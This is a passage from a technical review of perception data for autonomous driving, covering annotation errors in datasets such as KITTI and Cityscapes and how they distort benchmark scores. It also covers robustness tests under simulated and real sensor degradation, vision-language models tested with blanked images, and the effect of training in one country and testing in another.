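The rate of missing labels in KITTI falls from 57.4% to 2.4% when the auditors count only large, clear objects. Much of the higher figure is due to KITTI's own rules, since the new labels include objects in the "don't care" regions. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing labels are the main problem in all four datasets. Among large, clear objects, however, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. The earlier audit found the same reversal for large, clear KITTI pedestrians.

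The new labels are incomplete too. Experts who reviewed 600 KITTI images estimated that the original labels missed 41.5% of all visible objects and the new ones 11.6%. For Cityscapes the figures were 11.1% and 3.8%. An audit of this kind therefore measures the difference between a weaker and a stronger set of labels, and it can miss objects that both sets lack.

### Searching for errors automatically

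Relabelling is slow. In the KITTI pedestrian audit, annotators spent an average of 104 seconds drawing each box and 125 seconds checking what it contained. At that pace, relabelling all 39,597 original KITTI objects would take about 2,500 hours. Several teams have therefore written software that picks out suspicious labels for a person to check.

*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a program called Fixy. It looks for objects that an object detector follows through several frames but that no human labelled, and ranks them by plausibility. Fixy learns from existing labels how large cars, trucks and pedestrians usually are and how fast they move. An unlabelled object with a truck's volume and a steady, ordinary speed therefore ranks above one whose volume changes from frame to frame, which is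 probably a false detection.

Kang and colleagues tested Fixy on a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which had paid a professional firm to label it. They searched 46 scenes by hand and found errors in 32. One unlabelled car was enough for a scene to count, so this figure does not give the share of labels that were wrong. There were too many errors for the team to count them all. Some of the unlabelled vehicles were moving and within 20 metres of the recording car. On average, 69% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked suggestions for a scene were real errors, compared with 32% to 39% for simpler hand-written rules.

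An exhaustive check of a 15-second scene from the team's own dataset found 24 objects that had no label in any frame. Fixy had found 18 of them. It also found a motorcycle close to the car that was visible for less than a second and that both the labelling firm and an internal audit had missed. The team found only one case in which an otherwise labelled object briefly lost its label. When annotators missed an object in these datasets, they thus mostly missed it for as long as it was in view, so a detector trained on such a scene is trained on the same error in every frame.

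The design of an automatic search heavily affects which errors it finds. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) ranked labels by how strongly a trained detector disagreed with them and checked the 200 highest-ranked cases in each dataset. In KITTI they found 96 errors, of which 75 were boxes with no visible object inside. Many arose because annotators kept labelling an object while a bus hid it. None of the 96 was a missing label. In BDD100k, another driving dataset, they found 34 errors, 26 of them wrong classes.

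KITTI may have missing labels even though none appear on the list, because the reviewers skipped the "don't care" regions and the ranking favoured other kinds of error. In COCO, the same method at first found 50 errors, only one of which was a missing label. When Schubert and colleagues restricted the search to detections that overlapped no label, they found 125 missing objects. The 200 most suspicious cases are not a random sample, so nobody can derive an error rate from them.

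Even a well-designed search for label errors misses many of them. Penquitt and colleagues tested several methods on their relabelled KITTI pedestrians, in a version of the audit with 330 known errors. The methods can only flag objects that a detector proposes. YOLOX found at most 186 of the 330 errors, so it missed 44%, while Cascade R-CNN found 260 and missed 21%. When the team also counted very small pedestrians, the methods missed up to 66% of the errors. This weakness is hard to avoid if the detector was trained on the faulty labels.

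Penquitt and colleagues found that three specialised search methods did worse on their larger set of real errors than ranking a detector's unmatched detections by confidence. The ranking found 62% of the errors in KITTI, and 57% of its suggestions were correct. On Cityscapes it found 44% of the errors, and 28% of its suggestions were correct, so a reviewer would check between three and four suggestions for every real error found. The method of Schubert and colleagues, which had done very well on artificial errors, found only 25% of the real ones in KITTI. It used a different detector from the others, which may explain part of the gap.

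Penquitt and colleagues conclude from the 2025 audit that low-quality checking adds more errors than it removes. The cheapest way to check a box in the audit was to ask 11 people a single question, whether the object was a pedestrian, and this introduced several hundred new errors. Chance explains much of the problem. Suppose 70% of people would call a blurred shape a pedestrian, and the team accepts only shapes on which more than 80% of the answers agree. The shape would wrongly pass about 31% of the time with 11 answers and about 6% of the time with 48.

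### Boxes drawn for the wrong moment

Even careful annotators who correctly identify everything in a scene can misplace a box because of how lidar works. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, so it records objects in different directions at slightly different times. But a dataset usually gives the positions of all objects at one reference time. If an annotator fits a box tightly around the lidar points on a moving car, the box shows where the car was when the laser hit it, not where it was at the reference time.

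The error is the car's speed multiplied by the time difference. A car moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) travels 1 metre in 50 milliseconds, so a box fitted to points from 50 milliseconds after the reference time is 1 metre too far forward. At 30 m/s, a car travels 3 metres during a full scan.

Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found such errors in two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and in a private dataset belonging to the truck maker Traton. To correct a box, their program estimates the object's speed, acceleration and rate of turn from several frames and uses these to calculate where each lidar point would have been at the reference time. It then looks for a sequence of boxes that fits the shifted points closely and forms a path a real vehicle could follow.

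The corrected positions differed from the originals by up to 2.5 metres. Most of the difference was along the direction of travel and grew with speed, as expected from a timing error. It did not depend on the object's distance. Its direction also matched how each dataset handles time. Argoverse 2 includes lidar points from up to 100 milliseconds after the reference time, and its boxes tended to be too far forward. In the other two datasets, the lidar scans the side with most of the traffic before the reference time, and the boxes tended to be too far back.

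This agreement in direction is the best evidence that the errors are real, because the researchers had no independent record of where the vehicles were. They also report that the corrected boxes contain 17% to 30% more of the shifted lidar points, but some increase was inevitable because the program places boxes to contain as many of these points as possible. The typical size of the error is less certain because the team corrected only ten sequences from each dataset and, for Argoverse 2, chose the ten with the fastest traffic.

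A forward error is dangerous when the labelled vehicle is driving ahead of the car. A detector that has learned to place such vehicles 1 metre too far forward will overestimate the gap by 1 metre. An ordinary test may not show this, because the detector's output matches test labels that contain the same error.

### How label errors distort test scores

Label errors in the test data can lead developers to choose the wrong detector or release one too early. Suppose a test set contains 110 pedestrians, ten of them unlabelled. A detector that finds 90 of the labelled pedestrians and none of the unlabelled ones has a measured miss rate of 10%, although it really misses 18%. A better detector that also finds all ten unlabelled pedestrians has the same measured miss rate, and the test counts those ten detections as false alarms.

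Penquitt and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the average precision of six detectors on the original and new labels. Average precision ranges from 0 to 100% and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. All six detectors scored lower on the new labels for COCO and Pascal VOC, by up to about 7 points, but higher on those for Cityscapes.

The largest changes came on KITTI. RT-DETR, which had trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5% to 27.3%. Grounding DINO, which looks for whatever objects a user names, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%. Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable. The same detector leads on COCO and Pascal VOC with either set of labels, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO moves from fourth place to first.

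Part of the 51-point fall comes from a change in labelling rules rather than from label errors. KITTI's original labels leave out many small objects and everything in the "don't care" regions, so a detector trained on them learns to leave such objects out too. It then scores lower against the new labels because it follows the old rules. A KITTI score therefore measures how well a detector reproduces KITTI's labelling rules, which may differ from what a car needs to detect.

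Timing errors can also change a score by more than the difference between competing models. Justo Miro and colleagues randomly moved the Argoverse 2 test labels by distances typical of the errors they had found, and the average precision of a detector called VoxelNeXt fell from 30.5% to 26.0%. On the original labels, VoxelNeXt led an earlier detector, FSD, by 2.3 points. The effect is probably smaller across the whole dataset, since the error sizes came from its fastest sequences. The real errors also tend to go in one direction, unlike the random shifts in the experiment.

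### How label errors affect training

Errors in training labels seem to do less harm when they are random. Schubert and colleagues corrupted 20% of the training labels in BDD100k. They deleted 5%, gave 5% the wrong class, moved or resized 5%, and transferred 5% to other images, where the boxes usually enclosed nothing. They trained two detectors on the original labels and again on the corrupted ones. Average precision fell from 52.1% to 50.3% for one detector and from 56.8% to 52.9% for the other, a larger model. On an artificial dataset of letters pasted into photographs, the losses were 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points.

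A loss of at most 3.9 points is small for so many wrong labels, probably because the corruption affected all kinds of object equally. If annotators leave out 5% of pedestrians at random, the model can still learn what a pedestrian looks like from the other 95%. Real errors are rarely spread so evenly, and the audits found them concentrated among small and partly hidden objects. If annotators leave out most people of one kind, the model has few correct examples to outweigh the omissions. Fast vehicles whose boxes are all too far forward cause a similar problem, because adding more of them does not average out the error.

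The experiment was also limited to daytime images in clear weather, where objects are easiest to recognise. Schubert and colleagues reported an average over all classes, which could hide a larger loss for cyclists or pedestrians. Their larger model's performance fell more on both datasets, perhaps because it had more capacity to memorise wrong labels. They also cite a study of dental X-rays in which boxes of the wrong size considerably reduced a detector's performance.

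Retraining a detector on corrected labels would test more directly how much the real errors matter. Justo Miro and colleagues leave this for later work because their correction program is too slow to run on a complete dataset. In a first attempt at training with labels that record how far annotators agreed, Penquitt and colleagues slightly improved the match between the detector's confidence and human judgement. Kang and colleagues report that their detector, trained on audited data, did better than one trained on the Lyft data, which they attribute to the quality of the labels. But the two datasets also differ in their sensors and classes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the labels.

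The evidence so far supports cleaning the test data first. A modest amount of random error in the training labels may lower a model's score by a few points, but errors in the test labels can hide a weakness completely. Schubert and colleagues give the same advice, although they tested only random errors. Systematic errors need to be corrected in both the training and test data.

### Why the labels go wrong

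The private datasets of Traton and of Kang's team had the same faults as the public ones, although companies may label the data for their own vehicles more carefully than the makers of a public benchmark do. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a common industrial process in which software flags a vehicle's mistakes, annotators relabel those scenes, and developers retrain the model and send it back to the fleet. This process should remove some errors over time. The audits all concern cars, trucks or everyday photographs, so they provide no error rates for the data behind aircraft, ships or trains.

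For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) held 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. The companies included a carmaker, its suppliers and a data-labeling firm. The researchers sorted the annotation problems the experts described into 18 types.

| Kind of problem | Types |
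|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; privacy and compliance omissions; missing edge cases; selection bias; unsynchronised or uncalibrated sensors |
| Accuracy | Wrong class; bounding-box errors; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; errors driven by bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators' ignorance of the purpose; poor hand-offs; limited review and record-keeping; lack of common standards; misalignment between sensors |

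Some of these are errors in the data, such as a wrong class, while others are causes of error, such as ambiguous instructions. The researchers dropped any subject that came up three times or fewer. Four practitioners who later reviewed the list said that tired annotators and poor automatic labels are less common problems but still matter in practice. The interviews help to explain the errors that the audits counted, but they cannot show how often any of the 18 occurs or how much harm it does.

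Many missing labels result from unclear rules about what to label. One interviewee described instructions to label "relevant" pedestrians that did not define relevance, and a dispute over whether a person on a scooter counted. Another worked with a class list from the United States that did not include trams. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on labelling instructions that draws on the same interviews, gives the example of a construction worker whom the rules did not clearly include among pedestrians. Annotators who all follow such a rule will consistently leave out the same kind of person, and consistent omissions do the most harm in training.

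Writing longer instructions does not solve the problem. An expert at the labelling firm complained that annotators should not have to read 140 pages, while another interviewee thought guidelines could not be both concise and complete. Clients also change the rules during a project, for instance by adding a property to record, and the firm then has to send finished batches back. If some batches are still labelled under the old rules, identical objects carry different labels.

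Misplaced boxes have similar causes. If the instructions say to mark only the visible part of an object, annotators disagree about where a partly hidden car ends. Both the size and the direction of the error matter for safety. One interviewee, who worked on testing at a carmaker, warned against boxes that are too small, because a vehicle may then leave too little room around the real object.

Annotators could resolve some unclear cases themselves if they knew what the data were for, but they often do not know. A carmaker may pass its requirements to one supplier, which passes them to another, and details get lost. Some teams explain the rules only in meetings and never write them down. Several interviewees said that nobody tells annotators about their mistakes, so they keep making them. Saeeda and colleagues heard about this lack of feedback and about selection bias, such as too many sunny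 scenes, more often than about any other gap in completeness.

Automatic labelling is faster but introduces its own bias. Interviewees said annotators tend to approve whatever label the software suggests. Penquitt and colleagues measured this by asking people to classify objects with and without a suggested class. A suggestion raised the share of people choosing that class by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and about 6 points in Cityscapes, but did not raise it in KITTI. People may be easier to sway when an object is hard to recognise, which would make automatic suggestions least reliable for the unusual objects that already have few examples.

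Poor documentation makes the errors harder to find. One interviewee noted that datasets sometimes come with no explanation of how people labelled them. Justo Miro and colleagues could check for timing errors only because their three datasets record when the lidar captured each point, which most of the other driving datasets they considered do not. Abbaspour and colleagues find that most published work on driving datasets concentrates on size, sensor types and benchmark tasks. It gives little attention to turning the safety properties that ISO/PAS 8800 defines for road vehicles into requirements that can be measured and checked.

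Money limits how much of this a company can fix. Interviewees said that low pay makes it hard to attract annotators who understand driving, and that manually reviewing all the data would cost too much. One team halved its manual reviews, and wrong class labels remained in the unchecked data. The saving may not last. One data scientist in the companion paper said that correcting errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as proper labelling would have at the start.

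## Experiments with noisy and degraded sensor data

Accurate labels do not protect a navigation system from poor sensor readings on the road. To measure the harm, researchers usually add a defined degradation, called a corruption, such as fog or blur, to a clean recording and compare a model's output before and after. Most experiments use only recordings. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, also fed corrupted data to a real car while it was driving. They found that results on recordings poorly predicted which corruptions would make the car fail.

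### How each sensor degrades

A camera measures the light that reaches each pixel during an exposure. Glare from a low sun fills pixels to their maximum, so everything behind it appears the same white. In the dark, too little light arrives, and random variation in the number of photons becomes proportionally larger. The variation is about the square root of the average number, so it is 1% for a pixel that receives an average of 10,000 photons and 10% for one that receives 100. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs movement, since a car at 50 km/h travels 28 cm in a fiftieth of a second.

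Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. Fog scatters light out of the pulse on the way to an object and again on the way back, so the echo from distance R weakens by a factor of e^(−2αR), where α measures the density of the fog. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to simulate fog. Visibility is roughly the distance over which a beam loses 95% of its light. If visibility is 100 metres, an object 50 metres away returns only 5% of its clear-air echo, because the light travels 100 metres there and back. Droplets also reflect some light back to the sensor, and if their echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar reports a point in mid-air.

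Other conditions remove or add lidar points. A wet road weakens the echo from the ground until the sensor cannot distinguish it from noise. Snowflakes hide objects and create false points. Dark paint absorbs much of the pulse, another car's lidar can add stray pulses, and dust or insects block some of the beams until someone cleans the sensor.

Radar's radio waves are much longer than a fog droplet is wide, so they pass through fog easily. Its main problem is clutter, or unwanted echoes from guard rails, drain covers, bridges or, at sea, waves. Software can remove clutter by ignoring weak or stationary echoes, but it may then also ignore a small boat or a stopped car. Radar also reveals less about what an object is, so Gadd and Martini use a shorter list of classes when they label radar data.

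A satellite positioning receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing a signal that has travelled about 20,000 km. The signal is so weak by then that a small transmitter nearby can drown it out (jamming) or imitate it (spoofing). Buildings also cause errors, because a signal that bounces off a wall and travels 15 metres further can make the satellite seem up to 15 metres further away.

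Inertial units need no outside signal, so nobody can jam them, but their errors accumulate. A constant error b in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after time t. If b is 0.01 m/s², the position error is half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. An inertial unit can therefore guide a car through a short tunnel, but a ship that loses satellite positioning for an hour needs another way to correct its estimated position.

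### Errors in calibration and heading

A navigation system also needs an accurate estimate of which way the vehicle and its sensors are pointing. If that estimate is wrong by an angle θ, the estimated position of an object at distance d shifts sideways by d × tan θ. An error of 0.5 degrees produces a shift of about 44 cm for an object 50 metres away and 9 cm for one 10 metres away. If a pedestrian 50 metres ahead is standing 20 cm inside the car's path, the system may therefore place them 24 cm outside it.

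A wrong heading shifts everything the vehicle detects relative to its map, including the lane edges. A misaligned camera shifts only that camera's image, so a system that combines camera and lidar may match a pedestrian's lidar points with the image of the wall behind the pedestrian. Ordinary driving can cause such misalignment. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) mentions a driving dataset whose makers had to recalibrate their sensors almost every day.

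### How a corruption benchmark works

Dong and colleagues built three benchmarks, KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, by corrupting the validation data of three well-known driving datasets. They defined 27 corruptions, covering weather, sensor noise, motion, distorted objects and misalignment between sensors. Each has five severity levels, which gives 135 corrupted versions of the data. KITTI-C has only 24 of the corruptions, partly because KITTI does not provide the position and time of each frame. The detectors were trained on the original training data, so the benchmarks measure how well they handle corruptions they were not trained on.

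The main result is the relative loss of average precision (AP):

relative loss = (AP on clean data − AP on corrupted data) / AP on clean data

The lidar detector PV-RCNN scores 84.4% for cars on clean KITTI data and 52.4% in simulated snow, a relative loss of 38%. Its average over all corruptions is 72.6%, a relative loss of 14%. This average gives every corruption the same weight, however rare it is on real roads. Severity levels are also not comparable across corruptions, so level 3 fog may be far more dangerous than level 3 noise.

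Robo3D tests 34 lidar models under eight types of corruption at three severities. Kong and colleagues found that newer models with better scores on clean data often kept no larger a share of their score under corruption, and sometimes kept a smaller one. Dong and colleagues found that detectors with better scores on clean data usually also scored better on corrupted data. Both findings can be true because a detector that falls from 80% to 60% loses a larger share of its score than one that falls from 50% to 40%, but still scores higher on corrupted data.

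The RoboBEV benchmark tests systems that build a bird's-eye view from camera images, and the *MultiCorrupt* benchmark (2024) tests fused detectors, which combine cameras and lidar. The 2023 benchmarks KITTI-C and nuScenes-C remain in use. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) evaluates new fused detectors on both.

### Cameras, lidar and fused systems compared

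The table shows Dong and colleagues' results for three detectors on nuScenes-C. BEVFormer uses only cameras, CenterPoint only lidar, and BEVFusion both. The scores are average precision over ten object classes, in per cent, averaged over the five severities. A dash means the corruption does not apply.

| Corruption | BEVFormer (camera) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
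| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 66.1 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 |
| Random noise in camera images | 15.0 | – | 64.4 |
| Random noise in lidar points | – | 45.8 | 60.6 |
| Fast-moving objects | 20.2 | 44.3 | 51.6 |
| Part of the lidar's view lost | – | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Wrong vehicle position and heading | – | 11.0 | 27.6 |

BEVFormer, the camera detector, loses most of its score with noisy images and in snow, while CenterPoint and BEVFusion lose less than a tenth in snow. In fog, BEVFormer loses about a fifth of its score, the same share as BEVFusion and slightly less than CenterPoint. BEVFusion, which combines camera and lidar data, has the highest score in every row, which supports fitting both sensors. Teslas also rely on cameras, and US regulators have investigated crashes involving them in low visibility.

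Errors in the vehicle's own position and heading are among the most damaging corruptions for both detectors that use lidar, reducing CenterPoint's score by 81% and BEVFusion's by 60%. Lidar collects its points while the vehicle is moving, so software uses the vehicle's estimated movement to put them into a single frame. If the estimate is wrong, the points smear and objects lose their shape. However, the benchmark's errors are large, with noise equivalent to roughly one degree of rotation at the mildest level and nearly six at the most severe, compared with half a degree in the calibration example. The results therefore do not show how much a small error matters.

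Reporting only a detector's score for cars can hide a much worse result for pedestrians. In KITTI-C's simulated fog, PV-RCNN's score falls from 84.4% to 79.5% for cars but from 54.5% to 0.7% for pedestrians. Pedestrians return fewer lidar points than cars, which probably makes them easier to miss. But this can't be the whole explanation, because simulated snow reduces the car score by more than a third and barely affects the pedestrian score.

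A detector that fuses camera and lidar data can perform worse in bad weather than one that uses lidar alone. On KITTI-C, snow reduces the car score of Focals Conv, a fused detector, from 85.9% to 34.8%, while the lidar-only PV-RCNN scores 52.4% in snow. The simulated snow degrades both the camera images and the lidar data. Dong and colleagues suggest that weather lowers scores less on nuScenes because its training data include rain and other bad weather. This is plausible, but the two datasets also use different sensors and scoring rules, and their benchmarks simulate snow on lidar differently.

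### When one sensor fails

Sensor fusion provides a backup only if the system can work without the failed sensor. BEVFusion loses four points when its camera images are noisy. Its score falls to 27.2% when the lidar loses part of its field of view, even though its six cameras still cover the full circle. BEVFormer scores 41.7% with working cameras and no lidar. BEVFusion seems to have learned to depend on lidar, which always worked in its training data. Developers would probably have to train it with lidar data missing for the cameras to serve as a backup.

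Reducing a detector's dependence on one sensor can increase its dependence on another. FUTR3D, another fused detector, loses 12.9% of its score under camera noise, compared with 2.5% for TransFusion. But when data on the vehicle's position and heading are wrong, which distorts the lidar points, FUTR3D scores 31.9% and TransFusion 9.0%. Dong and colleagues attribute these differences to how heavily each design relies on images.

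A sensor can also fail by repeating old data. When one sensor's input freezes while the other keeps updating, TransFusion falls from 66.4% to 43.7% and BEVFusion from 68.5% to 49.0%. A frozen image can be sharp, so a check for blur or noise would not reveal the fault.

Misalignment between sensors had very different effects on the two benchmarks. On KITTI-C, it roughly halved the score of Focals Conv, to 43.0%, and reduced another fused detector's from 82.7% to 35.1%. On nuScenes-C, it lowered the scores of three fused detectors by less than half a point each. Both KITTI detectors attach image information to individual lidar points, so a small shift gives many points information from the wrong object. The nuScenes detectors combine the sensors at a later stage. KITTI scoring also requires predicted and true boxes to overlap closely, while nuScenes only compares the positions of their centres.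 These explanations are hard to separate without tests of both designs on the same dataset.

### From a lower score to a crash

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested 72 camera and lidar corruptions with a Volkswagen Passat on a public street that had parked cars and no lane markings. The car used two driving systems in turn. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images. The other grouped nearby lidar points into objects using fixed geometric rules, so its results show how poor detections affect driving but not how a learned lidar detector would perform.

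The team first applied each corruption to a 128-second recording. If their computer could apply it fast enough, they added it to the live sensor data while the car drove at a constant 20 km/h. They started with the highest severity and tried lower ones only after a failure. Some simulations were too slow to use on the road. Two snow simulations took an average of 22 and 36 seconds per lidar scan, whereas the car needed each scan within a fifth of a second.

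Results on the recording predicted failures on the road only moderately. For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on the recording and failure rate on the road was 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. None of the five camera tests with the largest steering errors on the recording were among the five with the highest failure rates on the road. Chance could explain part of this mismatch, because the 119 drives included only about one attempt at each combination of corruption and severity.

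In some cases, the degradation that caused smaller errors led to worse driving. Heavy image compression caused less than half the average steering error of simulated raindrops, but it made the car oversteer, while the car completed the route with raindrops at full severity. One method of thinning out the lidar points removed about a quarter of detections on the recording, yet the car still finished at the highest severity. A type of random lidar noise removed less than 4% of detections, but the car failed at all three severities and collided at two of them.

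The timing of errors probably explains some of these failures. During the drives, detected vehicles vanished and reappeared between frames, although in the runs it completed, the system kept track of at least 94% of vehicles within five metres on average. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that a brief disappearance at the wrong moment can cause a collision, and that repeated flickering prevents the planner from settling on a path. In the earlier braking calculation by Salay and colleagues, a tracker kept short gaps in detection from reaching the planner. Without enough of this protection, a system can crash even if its average detection score is good.

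In the camera system, a slight change in colour balance barely affected the average error but once changed the steering command by about a sixth of a turn of the wheel. The system has no separate planner between the image and the steering, so such a jump goes straight to the controls.

These experiments used one car on one street at low speed, so they cannot provide a crash rate. They do show that a low score on damaged recordings is neither necessary nor sufficient for a crash.

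### Whether synthetic weather predicts real weather

Dong and colleagues' synthetic rain seems about right for lidar but far too harsh for cameras when compared with the real rain in the nuScenes dataset. The lidar detector CenterPoint scores 56.1% in synthetic rain and 54.2% in real rain. The camera detector BEVFormer scores 25.0% in synthetic rain but 44.0% in real rain, slightly better than its 41.0% in real sunshine. Synthetic rain still ranks the detectors in much the same order as real rain does, and Dong and colleagues consider their synthetic weather broadly consistent with real weather.

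Real scenes are hard to compare because they differ in more than the weather. CenterPoint's score falls from 56.7% by day to 31.0% at night, even though lidar supplies its own light, so differences in the streets and objects recorded at night must account for much of the fall.

Different simulations of the same weather can also disagree. On the recording from the Passat, the lidar system kept 95%, 88% or 77% of its detections in simulated fog, depending on which of three simulations the researchers used. For snow, it kept between 35% and 96% across four simulations. Nobody had matched the simulations' severity levels, so part of the difference may come from how much snow or fog each one added. A claim that a system "works in snow" means little unless the developers say how they simulated the snow.

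The Passat also drove in real sun glare and with real raindrops. The original camera system failed in both simulated and real glare. It passed the test with simulated raindrops but failed all three runs with real ones. The real runs used a longer route, which may explain part of the difference, but passing the simulated test did not show that the car could cope with real raindrops.

Researchers studying fog can use DENSE, a dataset from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes its real fog samples, with visibility from 20 to 100 metres, and another 1,500 samples from a fog chamber. In a chamber, researchers can record the same objects with and without fog, which they can't do on an open road.

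### Driving models with damaged or missing images

Tests of end-to-end models often measure how far the model's path is from the one a human driver took. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that two such models, UniAD and VAD, stayed relatively close to the human's path under sensor corruption but had poor collision scores. Distance from the human's path is a limited measure of safety because a half-metre deviation may be safe in one direction but hit a parked car in the other.

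In the same benchmark, vision-language models, which process images and text together, were more stable under sensor corruption. But a model can be stable because it makes little use of the images. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility with a benchmark called DriveBench. They asked 12 vision-language models questions about driving scenes with clean images, with 15 kinds of corrupted images, and with completely black images.

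Most models' scores barely changed when the images were corrupted, while people's scores clearly fell. Results with black images suggest that some models answered without relying on the images. On questions about how an object was moving, which had three possible answers, random guessing would score about 33%. GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clean images and 59.5% with black ones, and the larger version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.0% with both. Other models did use the images, such as the larger version of Qwen2-VL, whose score fell from 60.0% to 23.5%.

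The models could do well without an image because the questions contained clues. Each question named the camera and gave the object's position in the picture, which makes some movements more likely than others. The models could also guess common answers. In the dataset from which Xie and colleagues drew their questions, "going straight" was the correct answer to about 79% of the questions about the car's own movement. The team rebalanced the answers, but models can still favor the usual one.

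Scores for written answers were even more misleading. Without any image, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on questions about what would happen next and what the car should do. DriveLM, a model adapted for driving, scored 68.7 out of 100 for planning with clean images and 65.2 without them. General advice such as keeping a safe distance is sensible in almost any scene, so an automatic marker can give it a high score. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and answering questions is not the same as driving, but any claim that a driving model is robust to damaged images needs a similar check with the images removed.

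### Whether the remedies carry over

Training on corrupted data produced the clearest improvement. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their camera system on its original images plus a copy of each with randomly chosen corruptions. They then compared the old and new versions on the road, with three runs in each condition.

| Real condition | Completed runs, original | Completed runs, retrained |
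|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The improvement carried over from synthetic damage to real damage, although the simulations were often crude. It may not extend to other streets, because the car trained and drove on only one. The retrained system was also trained on about twice as many images, which could account for some of the gain. The retrained system drove slightly more smoothly even in normal conditions.

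Dong and colleagues had much less success. They altered training data in several ways, such as deleting lidar points or mixing parts of different scenes, but this hardly improved robustness. One method raised a lidar detector's average score under corruption by less than a point, while the methods they tried on PV-RCNN lowered its average by more than four. Their methods added general variety to the data, whereas Lambertenghi's team trained on many of the same kinds of damage that the car later encountered.

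Kong and colleagues got better results by mixing lidar scenes. They tested a model that assigns a class to every lidar point. With its original error on corrupted data set at 100, mixing scenes reduced the error to 86. Training the model to give similar outputs with and without some of the points, and varying how it grouped them, reduced the error further to 83 but lowered accuracy on clean data by about one percentage point. Scene mixing did not help on wet ground, where missing road points limit what it can do.

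A change that helps a model handle one kind of corrupted data can make it perform worse on another. Many lidar models divide space into small cubes and process the points in each cube together. Kong and colleagues found that larger cubes helped their model with motion blur, because small shifts in position mattered less. Smaller cubes worked better with fog, snow and interference from other lidars. Choosing the cube size from a motion-blur test alone could therefore make the system worse in fog.

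Another approach is to repair the input before it reaches the detector. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* applies a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy data into clean data, to KITTI-C data with rain, fog and strong sunlight. Restoration can recover a faint outline, but if fog hides a pedestrian completely, the model has to fill in the missing area and could produce a clear image of an empty road. A fair test therefore has to measure missed pedestrians as well as image quality.

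*PriorEye* (2026) gives an end-to-end driving model stored images of the place where it is driving. When the developers overlaid real patterns of lens dirt, including fingerprints and handprints, on its camera images, the driving score fell less with the stored images than without them. Dirt on the lens doesn't affect the stored images, but they can't show a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road. The system also uses its satellite position to retrieve the images, so a position error could make it retrieve images of the wrong street.

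## Experiments with coverage gaps and changed conditions

A model can receive clean sensor data and still fail because its training data do not represent the place where it is driving. Researchers measure this effect by training a model in one place or condition and testing it in another. In one well-known experiment, a car detector trained in Germany lost most of its score on American roads, largely because it drew boxes of the wrong size around the cars. More training data usually brings a planner's path closer to a human driver's, but how much the driving improves varies between experiments.

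### How to measure the effect of a shift

A detector may score lower in a new place because of its training data or because the new scenes are harder for any detector. To separate these causes, researchers also train a detector on data from the new place, called the target, and give both detectors the same test. The difference between their scores is the loss due to training elsewhere.

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) made this comparison with five driving datasets. KITTI was recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, by day and in clear weather. Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo come from American cities, and nuScenes comes from Boston and Singapore. The team converted all five to one format and trained PointRCNN, a lidar detector, on each.

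A detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 82.5% on KITTI's own test scenes, counting only fully visible cars within 30 metres. On nuScenes it scored 13.3%, about 69 percentage points lower. Even a detector trained on nuScenes scored only 38.1% on nuScenes, so training on the wrong dataset explains about 25 percentage points of the drop. The other 44 reflect harder data, probably in part because the nuScenes lidar has 32 beams, compared with 64 for KITTI's, and so records fewer points on each car.

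### Car sizes in Germany and the United States

The largest gap appeared on Waymo, where the KITTI detector scored 11.9% and the Waymo detector 85.3%. The test counts a car as found only if the predicted box and the true box have an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.7, so a detector can find most of the cars and still score low. In tests on KITTI, Wang and colleagues lowered this threshold and found that, below about 0.4, detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the KITTI detector, because they had found the cars but drawn the boxes inaccurately.

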